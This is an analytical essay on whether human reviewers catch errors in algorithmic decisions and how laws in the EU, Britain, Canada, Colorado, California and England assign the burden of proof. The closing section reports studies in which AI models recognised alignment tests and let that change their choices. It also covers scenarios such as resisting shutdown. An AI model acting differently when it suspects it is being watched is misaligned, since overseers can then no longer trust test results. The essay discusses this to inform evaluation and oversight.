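Experience gives reviewers some protection against an AI's errors. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A hospital that relied on its most senior staff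 to catch the AI's errors would still have missed more than half of them. These figures only compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

Other recent experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall, but its wrong estimates led them to abandon correct assessments at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

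In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%. The cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting good advice. These studies count different things, so an office can't use them to find a typical rate at which reviewers catch errors and will have to measure its own.

The effort needed to overrule an algorithm also affects how often reviewers correct its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. If a caseworker can approve a decision with one click but has to fill in a form to overturn it, the office is encouraging approval.

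A reviewer may also lack authority. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that reviewers may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. It gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to set grades in 2020, when about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

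Telling reviewers about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to check. The EU's AI Act makes suppliers responsible for helping reviewers stay aware of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it comes partly from how the organisation using the system arranges the work.

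### Overturning correct decisions

A reviewer who resists automation bias can still do harm by overriding the system in the wrong cases. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich and summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers chose recommendations that were almost the same from both sources.

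When students had to accept the model's recommendation as it stood, 66% chose to use the model. Letting them adjust the recommendation raised that share to 73%, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust a recommendation that was badly wrong than one that was slightly wrong, which is the reverse of what a safety check should do.

The students had no special training, and a caseworker may know things about a claim that the system doesn't. Bail judges are a harder test because they are professionals who see the defendant's file. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges see a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and often override the recommendation.

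For each judge, the researchers measured how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again. They then estimated how many would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. As in the New York bail study, they used differences between judges to account for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

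Differences in strictness could explain the Dane County result, but they can't explain this one, because Angelova and colleagues hold the number of releases constant. Most of these judges were worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but this public pressure hardly changed misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can share the blame if the release goes wrong.

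### When people and AI do better together

The best overview of the evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in nearly all the combinations a person made the final decision. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

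Whether a human reviewer improves on an AI's decisions depends on which of them is more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, people and an AI judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, with the same experimental design, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

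This weakens the case for the compromise, because an office usually buys a system expecting it to beat its caseworkers. If it does, a caseworker who reviews its output will probably make the results worse than the system's own. On average, the office may still do better than it did with caseworkers alone, but this won't hold in every case. In the earlier example of 825 errors, caseworkers with an 8% error rate would have made 800 if they had decided the claims themselves.

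More recent AI has not changed the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23, which might have been an early sign of improvement. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that humans working with AI beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents did almost all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

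Some reviewers do improve on the algorithm, though. In the bail study, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They had about as many years of experience as the other judges but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm didn't consider, while the other judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. The other judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

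Because seniority doesn't identify the best reviewers, an office can instead check each person's overrides and give the power to overturn decisions to those who use it well. It can also tell reviewers how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had given any participants this feedback. Human–AI combinations tended to do better with feedback than without it, but the difference could be due to chance, and none of the studies had deliberately varied feedback. Explanations of the AI's output seemed to help only when people also got feedback.

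The reviewer can also decide before seeing the system's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 realistic medical cases, in which combining human and AI diagnoses gave better results than either alone because the two made different mistakes.

Suppose caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong, the system gets 5% wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 1,220 of 10,000 claims, and both will be wrong about 40. If a second caseworker settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, the office ends up with 244 + 40 = 284 errors, compared with 500 for the system alone. The gain would be smaller if the system had learned the caseworkers' mistakes. But a caseworker still has to decide every claim, so the office saves no labour.

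### Other reasons to keep a reviewer

A human reviewer can serve purposes other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles, including correcting errors, keeping things running when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility, and slowing the process down. They also warn against the "MABA-MABA trap" (from "men are better at, machines are better at"), in which policymakers add a person to fix an algorithm's weaknesses and overlook the new problems the combination creates.

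This is a good defence of review, but an office must say which role its reviewers are meant to play, because each role needs different evidence. If reviewers are there to keep claims moving during a breakdown, the office can switch the system off for a day and see whether they cope. If they are there to hear claimants, they need to speak to claimants before deciding, which a reviewer who only sees a screen can't do. Slowing decisions down can limit correlated error, since a faulty system does less damage if reviewers release 100 decisions a day than if it sends out 10,000 overnight, provided someone is looking for a pattern.

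Some of these roles don't require anyone to check every decision. A claimant who thinks a refusal is wrong can appeal to a person, and the office doesn't have to review the other decisions. Green objects that relying on appeals puts the work on people who have already been harmed and may not know they can appeal. The office can reduce this problem by phoning claimants before it refuses them, which also gives them a chance to correct the record.

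Taking responsibility is the reviewer's role most open to abuse. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen the system. Reviewers can fairly be held responsible for careless checks, but the people who bought a system with that error rate should answer for that decision.

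### Making the agency prove that review works

Green would start from the assumption that human oversight doesn't work and put the burden of proof on the agency that proposes it. The agency would first have to publish a report that justifies using the algorithm and gives evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm.

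In the report, the agency would check whether the use is one that no government should allow, which in Green's view includes facial recognition by police. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could do most or all of the work on a decision that needs little discretion, and Green accepts that too much human involvement might make the results worse. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of discretion. In cases between these two, people would keep deciding alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

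Those tests would begin in a laboratory with ordinary people, then move to the officials who would use the system, and monitoring would continue after launch. To show an improvement, the agency would also have to measure how well its officials perform without the algorithm, which would provide the human baseline that most offices lack.

The office could test reviewers by giving caseworkers 1,000 old claims with known answers, including 50 that the system got wrong. At ten minutes a claim, this would take only about a month of one person's work. If the caseworkers overturned 5% of the correct decisions, the office could be confident that they were doing more harm than good, even though 50 errors are too few to estimate precisely what share they catch. If reviewers fix about as many errors as they introduce, the office would need a much larger test to tell whether they help, but in that case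 review makes little difference to the number of errors.

Caseworkers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. Tests on members of the public are even weaker evidence. Cadets and civilians responded differently to the same kind of advice, and judges in one city differed greatly from each other, so a small office could use another office's test design but should be wary of relying on its results.

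Public approval is likely to be the more expensive stage. Green models it on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Hearings, like licensing, delay good systems as well as bad ones, and nobody knows whether a system is good until someone has tested it with its reviewers. So it would make sense to test systems first and hold hearings only on those that pass.

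A council also can't find out by voting whether reviewers catch errors, but it can decide whether the city should predict fraud at all, or how many wrongful awards are worth accepting to avoid a wrongful refusal. Green limits the scheme to high-stakes decisions, and the approval stage seems worthwhile mainly where people disagree about policy choices like these. A council vote on software that adds up contribution records would cause delay for little benefit.

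### Signs that review is nominal

The EDPS recommends that an organisation presume a system is deciding by itself if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The system has then replaced the human decision maker in practice, however the procedure manual describes the arrangement, and the supplier should have to prove as much as if there were no reviewer. An official can usually tell from the office's own records whether staff rely on the system this heavily.

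The easiest sign of a weak review to spot is that reviewers almost always agree with the system. If the system gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong and the reviewers overturn 10, they have caught at most 2% of its errors. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, reports that bank staff never contested the credit scores they received from the German company SCHUFA, and that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the scoring was a fully automated decision. But reviewers would also agree almost every time with an excellent system, so the office should slip in some claims with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. It should not set a quota of disagreements, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct decisions.

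A very short time per case is harder to explain away. A caseworker who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour day averages 72 seconds on each, which isn't long enough to read a medical report. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when an unreasonable workload causes a reviewer's errors, automation bias may be the wrong name for the problem. In that case, the remedy is to give reviewers fewer cases, and the manager who set the workload should answer for the errors.

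The last thing to look for is a record of the reviewer's reasons. It is better to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, as well as when the reviewer disagreed. If an office asks only about disagreements, as many would, agreeing becomes the easier choice and leaves no evidence of what the reviewer checked. For each sampled case, the reviewer should write a sentence naming the document that settled the claim. If that document is a medical report that isn't in the file, the reviewer probably didn't check the claim.

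## Writing the burden into law

From January 2027, an employer in Colorado who says that a recruiter did more than accept an algorithm's score may need records of the recruiter's review to prove it. Other lawmakers have put the burden of proof in different places, and English courts start from the assumption that a computer worked correctly. The main designs compare as follows:

| Law | What it presumes | Who must rebut it | With what evidence | Who enforces it |
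|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 law | Nobody may judge a person's behaviour by an automated profile alone | Originally nobody could | None | Data protection authority, courts |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Full automation of significant decisions is unlawful | The organisation that automates | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent | Data protection authorities, courts |
| Britain, 2025 Act | Full automation is lawful, except with sensitive data | For sensitive data, the organisation | Explicit consent, or a legal ground plus a strong public interest | Information regulator, courts |
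| Canada, federal directive | A person makes the final decision if the impact is high | The department can only show that the impact is lower | A scored questionnaire | The government itself |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | A high-risk system needs human oversight | The developer must show that its design allows this | Technical documents | National regulators |
| Colorado, 2026 Act and rules | A score that the decision maker saw affected the decision | The organisation that used the score | Records of an independent review | Attorney general only |
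| California, rules for 2027 | No presumption: the rules apply only if software replaces human judgment | Nobody | Not applicable | Privacy agency, attorney general |
| England, computer evidence | The computer worked correctly | Whoever disputes its output | Signs of a fault | Trial courts |

### Forbidden unless an exception applies

France's data protection law of 1978 was one of the first to restrict automated decisions. It barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

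France has since relaxed the rule for its own officials. Under a 2018 reform, they may fully automate many individual decisions if they tell people about the automation, use no sensitive data and can explain in detail how the system treated each person. The Constitutional Council approved the reform on the condition that officials do not rely solely on a system that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. Officials therefore have to prove that they understand and control the system, but not that it decides well.

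The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, has a similar rule for all organisations. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so an organisation that automates such a decision has to show which exception applies.

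Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 of the GDPR was a ban or only a right that people had to claim. If people have to claim it, a company can automate decisions until somebody objects, and most people won't know they can object. The EU's Court of Justice treated it as a ban in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company.

SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan. The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by adding a person who approves whatever the system recommends. The court didn't specify how strongly a bank must rely on a score,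 or what evidence would show that it does.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would reword the three current exceptions as situations in which organisations may fully automate significant decisions. It would also make the contract exception easier to use. At present, a bank whose staff could assess a loan application may struggle to show that automation is "necessary". Under the proposal, the bank could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

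The proposal is not yet law. The EU's governments agreed their position on the data protection part of the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Nine days earlier, Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the governments, the European Parliament and the Commission had not yet begun negotiating the final text of this part. The existing Article 22 applies until they agree on one, and the proposed wording could change.

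The new contract exception would make little difference to a benefits office, because claimants have no contract with it. The office would normally need a law authorising automation, both now and under the proposal. So the legislature decides whether the office can automate, and it can authorise a system that makes more mistakes than the caseworkers or reject one that makes fewer.

### Britain's change of default

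Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions came into force on 5 February 2026. An organisation that uses ordinary personal data can now fully automate a significant decision on almost any lawful ground. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

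This reverses the presumption. A British lender no longer needs to fit its system into one of three exceptions before switching it on. Good systems can therefore start sooner, but correcting bad ones depends largely on rejected applicants realising that something is wrong and complaining. As with Robodebt, this relies on the people with the least evidence.

The Act keeps the old default for sensitive data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation can fully automate a significant decision that uses such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

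Disability claims consist largely of health data, so a British benefits office can't use the 2025 Act's looser rule for them. The office may already have a basis in law, because the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. But it would still have to show a substantial public interest. Showing that the computer has a lower error rate than caseworkers would be a sensible way to do that, although the 2025 Act doesn't require it.

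These limits apply only when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could change which decisions the limits cover without a new Act.

### Canada's high-impact decisions

Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It covers systems that assist officials as well as systems that replace them, so a department can't avoid the directive by having someone sign each decision.

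Before a department uses a system, it answers a questionnaire that produces an impact level from one to four. Level one is for decisions with minor effects that are easy to undo, and level four is for decisions with very serious effects that the department can't undo. At levels three and four, a person must make the final decision.

Reversibility is a good basis for the impact levels, but at the top two an official must make the decision regardless of the evidence, even if the department proves that its system makes half as many mistakes as its officials. The department can avoid this requirement only by showing that the impact is lower. It fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has a reason to understate the impact, though the directive requires it to publish the results, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

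Canada's immigration department divides the work more usefully for some visitor visas. Its software can approve the eligibility part of a routine application, but it can't refuse an application or recommend refusal. Officers decide the rest and make the final decision. Applicants therefore can't lose a visa through a software error, although those the software doesn't approve may wait longer. The remaining risk is that the software approves people an officer would have refused, which the department can measure by having officers recheck a random sample of approvals.

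The directive applies only to federal departments, and the government itself enforces it. A person who has lost a benefit can ask a court to review the decision, but the directive gives them no separate right to compensation.

### Oversight as a product duty

The EU's AI Act puts the burden on the developer before an office starts using the system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, decide not to use it, and stop it. The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits.

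The developer must document that its system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the developer checks its own compliance, and national regulators can demand the documents later. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system. A system with clear explanations and a large stop button could meet this requirement even if the reviewers in a particular office overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. To find out whether they do, a regulator would have to test the system with those reviewers, and the developer can't do that for every customer.

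These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, which is already law, delayed them. Rijo gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A benefits office that installs a system before December 2027 still has to comply with the GDPR, but it can't count on the developer having met Article 14.

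The AI Act is also not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so a European copy would probably fall outside Article 14. The GDPR would still apply, because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

### Presumed influence in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. Its main duties apply only if an algorithm's output "materially influences" a decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

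An outsider can rarely prove that a score affected an outcome, because the evidence is in the recruiter's head or the employer's files. The Act therefore lets the attorney general create presumptions, and the attorney general adopted rules containing one on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rule, which presumes material influence if the output is something like a rank, score or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision.

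The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence about whoever made the decision. Relevant evidence includes whether that person:

- independently reviewed substantial information besides the algorithm's output
- had enough time to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- knew the subject well enough

It also helps if the organisation has made a decision that went against the output.

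In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees an AI score for each. The rules still presume that the score mattered, because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the manager's review. But if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the employer has no rebuttal.

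An official checking whether human review is real would look for much of this evidence. Decisions that went against the algorithm's output are the weakest item, because an employer could produce a few by deliberately passing over top-ranked candidates. Doing so would be unfair to those candidates and would prove nothing about the other decisions.

The employer could get better evidence from an experiment that hides the scores from recruiters for a random half of its vacancies. If recruiters hire the top-scoring candidate 60% of the time when they see the scores and 35% of the time when they don't, the scores clearly affect their choices, whatever the recruiters believe. If the two figures are about the same over several hundred vacancies, the scores probably have little effect.

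An employer that can't rebut the presumption hasn't broken the law, but it must tell applicants that it uses the system and give anyone it rejects an explanation within 30 days. A rejected applicant can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Staney reports that the employer must complete the review within 45 days, and that AI "may not assist" in it. The ban on AI prevents a second system from confirming the first one's decision, but it also rules out tools that could help the reviewer find a mistake.

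An employer has these duties no matter how accurate its scoring system is. It has none of them if it can show that its managers decided independently.

The Act exempts most health-care providers and health insurers that federal privacy law covers, except when they make employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and tell patients more when they use it to decide who gets financial help. A public benefits office should check whether the Act applies to it. The Act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but places the duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a private contractor better than a state agency.

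### Objections to the Colorado rules

Business groups argued that the presumption is too broad. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's.

The August draft offered two versions of the presumption. According to the law firm Ogletree, one applied when the decision maker had reviewed the output and the outcome matched it. An employer could rebut that version by showing that the decision maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) predicted that organisations would find the other version easier to satisfy. The attorney general chose that version for the October draft.

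The October draft still required the outcome to match the output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A good reviewer and a good algorithm will often agree even if neither affects the other. If they choose between two answers, are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree in 82% of cases.

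The objection is correct within its limits, but the presumption only makes the employer produce the evidence, most of which the employer has. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, depends on whether the organisation reviewed the score, and disagreement now counts as evidence for the employer. This answers the complaint about correlation without giving the Chamber the narrower rule it wanted.

Crenshaw also wanted the rules to exempt tools that only apply fixed criteria set by people, because such tools exercise no discretion. Robodebt is a strong argument against this exemption because it applied a fixed rule.

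His complaint about timing is more persuasive, because an employer can't produce records of reviews that its managers never documented. The rules apply from 1 January 2027, about six weeks after they were adopted by the attorney general, who offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust.

Civil society groups thought the October draft was too weak. Kara Williams of the privacy group EPIC told a public hearing that many of the rules would let organisations "continue to avoid responsibility". The rebuttal does make this possible for employers. A manager could glance at a CV and write "reviewed CV and work samples", and someone would have to compare that record with the time the manager spent to find out how cursory the review was.

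### Who can enforce it

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation looks fixable, the attorney general must give the organisation 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Rejected applicants get no new right to sue, but they can still sue for discrimination under older laws. The Act gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming the department will need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers most large employers, landlords and lenders in the state.

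For now, even the attorney general can't enforce it. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. All sides asked to suspend enforcement, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado addressed that request in its *Minute Order* (2026) of 27 April. According to the terms quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, the suspension covers both the 2024 law and its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to make that request.

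If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, xAI's 28 days end on 17 December. But Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final, so the 28 days may not have started. Either way, the Act will almost certainly take effect on 1 January with enforcement suspended. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that the order protects violations during the suspension from later investigation and penalties. Until the court rules, then, an employer that ignores the presumption risks little from the attorney general.

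### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but a company can avoid them more easily by keeping a person involved. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules don't apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

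Suppose a manager in California and another in Colorado each interview all their candidates, see the AI scores and have full authority to decide. In California, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. In Colorado, the employer is covered unless it has evidence of the manager's review. The two tests use similar criteria, but if nobody kept records, the Colorado employer is covered and the California employer has a good chance of avoiding the rules.

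California's rules don't cover government agencies or most small businesses, whereas Colorado's Act has no minimum size. But a company that falls under California's rules has heavier duties than it would in Colorado. It must tell people before it uses the system and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

One exception in California comes close to requiring proof of performance. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the system "works for that purpose" without unlawful discrimination. That gives employers a reason to test their systems. But the exception sets no minimum for how well a system must work, so a system could pass while choosing worse employees than the managers did.

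### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that this requirement was impractical and served little purpose. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

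At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon had faults that could make money appear to be missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 branch operators and staff of offences such as theft and false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of these prosecutions.

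Seema Misra, one of the people convicted, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault and repeatedly asked for more of its records, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu had the technical evidence.

The presumption gave defendants only the burden of producing some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution kept the burden of persuading the jury of their guilt. But defendants couldn't point to a fault in a system whose error logs they had never seen, and some pleaded guilty to avoid a more serious charge. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems, and said that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining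 convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The old requirement was probably too weak to have prevented the scandal. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly, and a Post Office manager could have said the same about Horizon. A better rule would require the organisation that runs a system to hand over its error logs, its list of known faults and the names of everyone who can alter the data remotely. If the organisation didn't comply, the court could refuse to rely on the system.

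In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. It wanted the reform to leave out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. That is reasonable, because fully investigating every device would halt ordinary trials. The more important distinction is between a record that a witness or a bank statement can confirm and a figure that only the system can produce.

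A benefits office can create the same problem outside the criminal courts. If its system reports an overpayment and the appeals tribunal assumes the system is right, the claimant has to disprove a calculation she can't inspect. The office can avoid this by giving her the calculation and the data behind it, and by telling the tribunal about any known fault that could have affected her claim.

### The missing human baseline

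None of these laws explicitly requires anyone to measure how well people make the decision now. Article 22 of the GDPR and Britain's replacement for it require a legal ground or safeguards. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy, but not to compare it with people's. Colorado's Act requires developers to disclose known limitations, but not to test accuracy. Canada's directive comes closest, since departments must state in a questionnaire what improvement they expect from automation, but they can answer without having counted their officials' mistakes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets a human standard, but nobody has measured it.

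Privacy and consumer protection laws understandably focus on people's rights against whoever makes a decision. An office can therefore comply with all of these laws and still replace its caseworkers with a worse system. It can also break one of them by using a system that would have made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers.

A legislature could require any office that plans to automate a decision to first publish how often its staff get the decision wrong and how often the system does on the same cases. Neither a licensing scheme nor a duty to automate would work well without these error rates. To measure them, experienced reviewers could spend an hour on each of 1,000 claims, which would take less than 1% of a year's staff time in an office with 100 caseworkers. The legislature could exempt decisions where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo.

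## Judging AI systems whose tests may not predict their conduct

Publishing the error rates of caseworkers and a system on the same claims helps only if the system keeps behaving as it did in the test. Every comparison of track records relies on this assumption, whether it covers benefit claims or driverless miles.

The assumption is fairly safe for a fixed scoring rule. The Public Safety Assessment, the checklist in the Dane County bail trial, gives the same score to the same facts whether a researcher or a court clerk enters them. Its record can still mislead if defendants change or clerks start recording the facts differently, but officials can check the data for those changes.

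Predicting conduct from test results is much less safe for an AI agent, a general model that carries out a task over many steps. In a benefits office, an agent might read a claim, look up records, phone the claimant and issue the decision. It may detect signs that it is being tested and act differently. It will also face situations that no tester thought of. If every office in the country uses the same model, any flaw that the tests missed will lead to the same errors in all of them.

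### Recognising a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new AI models before their release. Some tests examine a model's *alignment*, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people set. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

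A model may suspect that it is being tested and still act as usual, just as a caseworker may who wonders whether a file is a training exercise. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes a measurement by Anthropic that comes closer to conduct. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine transcripts of an automated audit. In 43% of them, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The share for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the effect made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

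Suppose a tester runs 3,000 cases and sees no serious misconduct. If the system behaves the same way in use, the reasoning behind RAND's 275 million miles gives 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 case in 1,000. But if the system always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the cases where it doesn't suspect one are informative. If it suspects a test in 43% of cases, 1,710 informative cases remain, and the tester can rule out only rates above about 1 in 570. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, 120 remain, and the tester can rule out only rates above about 1 in 40.

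The true position could be better than this, because a model may behave just as well when it doesn't suspect a test, or worse, because the cases in which it suspects nothing may be the least important ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of AI, such as resisting shutdown.

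It also matters how often a model suspects a test when there isn't one. A model that suspects a test in 96% of tests could limit its good behaviour to tests if it also suspects one in only 5% of real cases, but it could hardly do so if it suspects one in 90% of them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it.

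A benefits office can hide a test from an AI system more easily than a laboratory can. In a silent run, the claims are real and arrive in the usual way, so the system has little evidence that it is being tested, unless its instructions reveal the test. But the office can't use ordinary claims to find out what the system would do if a minister told it to refuse everyone from one town. It would have to invent that situation, and the system might recognise it as invented.

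### Mistaking real people for a test

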